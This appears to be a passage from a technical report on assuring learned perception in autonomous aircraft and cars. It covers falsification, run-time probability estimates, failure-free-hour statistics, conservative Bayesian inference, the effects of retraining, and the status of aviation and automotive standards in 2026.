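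The modular example is a car with automatic emergency braking that approaches a stationary car on a desert highway. Beyond 30 metres, only a neural network that uses camera images can detect the stationary car; at shorter distances, the system relies on radar. A car that brakes at 6 metres per second squared can stop within 30 metres from at most 19 metres per second, or 68 kilometres per hour. At highway speeds, its safety therefore depends on the network. Kaur and colleagues choose the property that the network never misclassifies the stationary car.

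Each camera image has 1,000 by 600 pixels in three colours, which is far too many numbers for existing verification tools. The evidence comes instead from falsification, an automated search for failures:

1. Approximate the network by a simple function of the stationary car's position.
2. Sample positions and collect those where the approximation misclassifies the car.
3. Turn those positions back into images and test the actual network on them.

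Even if the network classifies all these images correctly, the argument still needs a claim that the network makes no errors at other positions. Kaur and colleagues mark this claim as undeveloped and call for techniques that could support it. The property is also stricter than safety requires, since a car that misses the obstacle in one frame at 200 metres has plenty of time to brake if it detects the obstacle in the next. Engineers could derive a weaker property from the controller, as Păsăreanu and colleagues did for TaxiNet. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* adds that these derived assumptions can serve as run-time monitors and as local specifications for training and testing.

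The example of the holistic pattern is a model race car in an empty hallway, steered by a small network that turns 1,081 lidar distances into steering commands. The tool Verisig checks the network together with equations for the car's motion and the lidar's readings. A successful check covers every starting position in a stated set, but only in a model where the lidar has no noise. Kaur and colleagues consider the accuracy of such observation models one of the main open problems, because the real environment is complex and uncertain.

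The choice of pattern matters most when developers replace the network. In a modular argument, the proof about the controller still holds, and they need new evidence only that the new network has the required property. In a holistic argument, they have to analyse the whole loop again, but this pattern works even if nobody can state a useful property for the network. The safety case for the taxiing aircraft could combine the two, with a contract as the main argument and recorded runs of the complete aircraft as a check on it. Kaur and colleagues offer their two cases as illustrations and do not claim that either car is safe.

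### An estimate that changes during the journey

Developers usually complete an assurance case before the system enters service. In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) add the probability that a taxiing aircraft is actually within 2 metres of the centreline. Software recalculates this probability while the aircraft taxis. The 2-metre limit is based on advice from professional pilots.

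The software calculates this probability with a dynamic Bayesian network, a model of how uncertain quantities influence one another from one moment to the next. The Kalman filter is a special case. The calculation works roughly as follows:

1. Divide the width of the runway into nine strips, seven of which lie within 2 metres of the centreline.
2. Start with the previous probability of each strip. Use the perception network's last estimates of position and heading, which determined the steering, to predict where the aircraft has moved.
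3. Pass the new image to a separate classifier, made of 280 decision trees, which assigns its own probability to each strip. Combine this with the prediction.
4. Give the image less weight if a detector flags it as unlike the training data.
5. Add up the probabilities of the seven inner strips.

The software can also repeat the prediction without new images to forecast the next two seconds. The researchers chose this period because an aircraft that crosses the 2-metre line could leave the runway in about that time. If the probability of being beyond the line reaches 30%, the claim of safe taxiing no longer holds, and the aircraft can slow down or stop. The threshold is an engineering judgement that balances the risk of leaving the runway against too many needless stops.

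In one simulated scenario, the calculated probability of being within 2 metres was about 95%. That probability applies to a single moment, so it is not evidence that the aircraft completes 95% of its journeys safely, let alone that it fails less than once in a million hours.

Asaadi and colleagues then compared the perception network's estimates with the new calculation in conditions that were not used to develop either. The first three rows of the table are for a network trained on afternoon images, and the last two are for one trained on clear-weather images.

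| Test conditions | Positions beyond 2 m detected: network | Positions beyond 2 m detected: calculation | Positions within 2 m recognised: network | Positions within 2 m recognised: calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 a.m. | 95% | 100% | 85% | 100% |
| Clear, 10:15 a.m. | 87% | 100% | 83% | 100% |
| Overcast, 7:30 a.m. | 85% | 100% | 87% | 100% |
| Overcast, 12:15 p.m. | 1% | 99% | 100% | 80% |
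| Clear, 11:45 a.m. | 20% | 80% | 100% | 98% |

Under an overcast sky at noon, the network wrongly placed the aircraft within the limit in 99% of the cases where it was outside. The calculation caught nearly all of these cases. Much of the improvement may come from the decision trees, which are in effect a second perception system trained on images with known positions. If so, the experiment tests redundancy as much as quantified assurance.

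The calculation also raised false alarms for a fifth of the safe positions in those conditions. If the aircraft were within the limit 99% of the time, only about 5% of the alarms would be genuine. Asaadi and colleagues call themselves cautiously optimistic and acknowledge that their validation is not exhaustive. They ran all the tests in a flight simulator at constant speed, and they do not report how many test images they used to calculate each percentage.

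The running estimate is one component of a dynamic assurance case, which changes along with the system. *Assurance-based Learning-enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, by Karsai, Koutsoukos and colleagues, describes software with a similar aim, which continuously checks a safety argument against the available evidence. Asaadi and colleagues would let numbers change during a mission but revise the written argument only between missions, because the argument's main purpose is to convince people.

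### What failure-free hours can show

Engineers can also operate the complete system for a long time and count failures. If failures occur independently at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability of none in *n* hours is e^(−λ*n*). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which a record without failures would have had a probability of only 5%:

e^(−λ*n*) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

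Showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours takes about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft operating day and night would need about 340 years. If one failure occurs, the test must run for about 4.7 billion hours, more than half as long again.

The target of one in a billion comes from the rule that a catastrophic failure should never occur in the life of an aircraft type. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that all the aircraft of one type together make between 100 million and a billion flights of about 90 minutes. They say one billion hours of testing are needed, instead of three billion, because they use a weaker criterion. After *n* hours without a failure, and with no other information, the probability of another *n* hours without one is about 50%.

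For cars, Bloomfield and Rushby consider a target of one death per billion miles, about a tenth of the present US rate. At 25 miles per hour, this is one death in 40 million hours, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. (Their paper gives 4 × 10⁻⁷, apparently by mistake.) Showing that cars meet this target takes three billion miles without a death. The driverless taxis in China and the United States in 2025, about 8,000 vehicles, would need seven and a half years to cover that distance if each drove 50,000 miles a year. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the public to demand cars at least 100 times safer than human drivers, which would take 30 billion miles to show.

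These figures also assume that future hours resemble past ones. Three billion hours on dry runways would be no evidence about snow.

Engineers cannot avoid the problem by measuring the network alone and calculating the rest. In 2023, Fenn and colleagues found no broadly accepted technique for determining the failure rates of machine-learning components. One group claimed to have determined these rates for a safety-critical aviation application but withheld the details of its method from the public.

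### Credit for prior evidence

Aircraft makers meet their targets without billions of hours of testing because regulators also consider how engineers designed and checked the system. Bloomfield and Rushby treat this evidence as a probability *p* that the system contains no dangerous fault. If it does contain one, its failure rate is unknown. Let *x* be the probability that a faulty system would survive *n* hours of testing. After a test without failures, the probability of another 10*n* hours without one is

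(*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*¹¹) ÷ (*p* + (1 − *p*)*x*)

Conservative Bayesian inference uses the value of *x* that makes this result as low as possible.

| Probability *p* of no fault before testing | Lowest probability of 10*n* more hours without failure |
|---|---|
| 95% | 96.4% |
| 50% | 59.6% |
| 10% | 15.7% |
| 0% | 0% |

With *p* at 95%, a test of 10,000 hours can support a claim about the next 100,000 hours, which might be the fleet's first year of service. If the fleet completes that year without a failure, those hours support a claim about the next million, when more aircraft are flying. Bloomfield and Rushby call this bootstrapping. Without the prior evidence, the 10,000-hour test would show only that the failure rate is below 3 per 10,000 hours, which allows up to 30 failures in the first year.

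However, nearly all the confidence comes from *p*. If *p* is 95%, the probability that the system will never fail is already 95% before any testing, and the test adds little more than one percentage point. Someone therefore has to justify *p*, for example from the record of earlier systems built to the same standard.

This is very difficult for a neural network. Engineers know that a perception network makes errors, so the probability that it is free of faults is close to zero, and the last row of the table gives no extra credit for testing. Bloomfield and Rushby also warn that systems with learned components may not qualify for this kind of inference, because traditional assurance methods do not suit them. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) proposes a Bayesian method in which engineers specify only part of their prior beliefs and make worst-case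 predictions from operational data. They still have to defend the part they specify.

The monitor and the backup are better candidates if they are conventional programs. Suppose the network makes a dangerous error once in 1,000 hours, and engineers are 99% sure that the monitor and the backup together would handle every such error. An accident requires both a network error and a fault in the monitor or the backup, so the expected accident rate is at most 0.001 × 0.01 per hour, or one in 100,000 hours.

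This calculation assumes that the estimate of the network's error rate would be the same whether or not the protection has a fault. It does not require the network and its protection to fail independently from hour to hour, which nobody can validate. The 99% confidence in the protection also has to cover errors from causes that nobody foresaw, and it is hard to defend if the monitor itself uses learned perception. Reaching one accident in a billion hours would require 99.9999% confidence, which few engineering arguments can justify.

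### After a software update

Operating evidence is specific to one version of the software. Suppose 1,000 vehicles drive ten hours a day and the maker retrains the network every month. Each version collects about 300,000 hours, so even a record with no failures shows only that it fails less than once in 100,000 hours, however long the fleet has been in service. To count hours from earlier versions, the maker must argue that the new network is at least as safe. A better average score is not enough, because retraining can correct many harmless errors and introduce a few dangerous ones.

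Retraining affects other kinds of evidence differently:

| Evidence | After retraining |
|---|---|
| Proof that the controller is safe under the perception contract | Still valid |
| Error rates and conformal calibration | Engineers must measure them again on labelled images |
| Monitor based on the network's internal features | Engineers must recalibrate it because the features have changed |
| Recorded runs of the complete machine | Engineers must record new ones because the new network may lead the machine to different states |
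| Hours without failure | The count starts again unless the maker can show that the change does not reduce safety |

Measuring error rates again takes little work if the labelled images already exist. But developers tend to keep the versions that do best on those images, so with repeated use the score gradually overstates performance on new images. Records are also important. The design software that Karsai and colleagues present tracks the origin of all training data and experiments, so engineers can find out which network produced which results.

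A network that learns during operation is even harder to assure. Asaadi and colleagues point out that such learning can invalidate an assurance case a regulator has already accepted. Fan and Lin's self-adaptive robot, for example, becomes a system with no operating record each time it repairs itself, and the change may happen faster than anyone can assess it.

### Where the rules stand in late 2026

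Seven standards and sets of rules are most directly relevant to these systems. Some apply to aircraft and others to road vehicles, and most are voluntary.

| Document | Status | What it requires for learned perception | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE ARP6983 / EUROCAE ED-324 | Draft | A controlled process for data, training and verification | No learning in operation, and no learned component above development assurance level C |
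| EASA rules on AI | Proposed | Assurance of the learning process | No final rules yet |
| ASTM F3269 | Published, voluntary | A monitor and backup around a complex function | Relies on the wrapper, not on assurance of the network |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022, voluntary | A search for conditions in which a car is unsafe although nothing has broken, such as a missed pedestrian in low sun | Does not cover component faults or cyberattacks |
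| ISO/PAS 8800 | Published in 2024, voluntary | Safety requirements and evidence for AI in road vehicles, including its training data | A specification, not a full ISO standard |
| UL 4600 | First published in 2020, voluntary | A safety case for the autonomous product | Does not set a required failure rate |
| UN regulations on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026, with conflicting reports of the start date | A safety case, and performance at least as good as a competent human driver's | Judge the whole driving system |

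ARP6983/ED-324 is the closest thing to a dedicated aviation standard for machine learning. The goal is for aviation regulators to endorse it as an acceptable way to comply with their rules (Pai, *Machine learning failure modes and failure rates*, 2023). An early ballot drew about 1,800 comments, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), which gave a publication target of June 2026. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed the standard as a draft, with a new target of 31 December.

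The 2025 draft covers only supervised learning, in which a network learns from labelled examples, and only if training ends before the network enters service. It defers reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, to a later edition. It also excludes information security and human factors. The image attacks that GUARDIAN defends against therefore need separate treatment, as does the inattention of human supervisors that contributed to the Tempe crash.

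If leaving the runway could be catastrophic, the aircraft's taxiing function needs level A, but the draft limits learned components to level C. The network could then serve only as a level C component inside a level A wrapper, and the design would still have to meet Fenn and colleagues' conditions, including a monitor that detects every dangerous failure.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, is also still preparing its rules. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency had not yet published its responses to comments on a first proposal from November 2025, and that a second proposal was due to follow. A June 2026 concept paper extends EASA's guidance to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, its category for the most autonomous systems. *Formulating an Engineering Framework for Future AI Certification in Aviation* (2025)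 reports criticism that developers can verify some of EASA's objectives for assuring the learning process only by experiment and cannot verify others at all.

ASTM F3269 describes run-time assurance, and Bloomfield and Rushby cite its 2017 edition as guidance for unmanned aircraft. An ASTM standard does not bind manufacturers by itself, but a regulator can accept it as one way to comply with its rules. AVweb's *FAA Accepts Updated Part 23 Certification Standards* reports that the FAA did this for F3264-25, an ASTM standard for small aeroplanes. Manufacturers do not have to follow that standard and may propose other methods for the FAA to consider.

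The UN rules set the firmest requirement for road vehicles, and evidence for it is easier to collect than evidence for an aviation target. At the US rate of about ten fatal accidents per billion miles, 300 million miles without a fatal accident would show with 95% confidence that a fleet is safer than the average driver. Eight thousand taxis, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would cover that in nine months. But the average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so matching a competent human driver is a higher standard. The maker would also have to leave the software unchanged for those nine months, or show that no update made it less safe.
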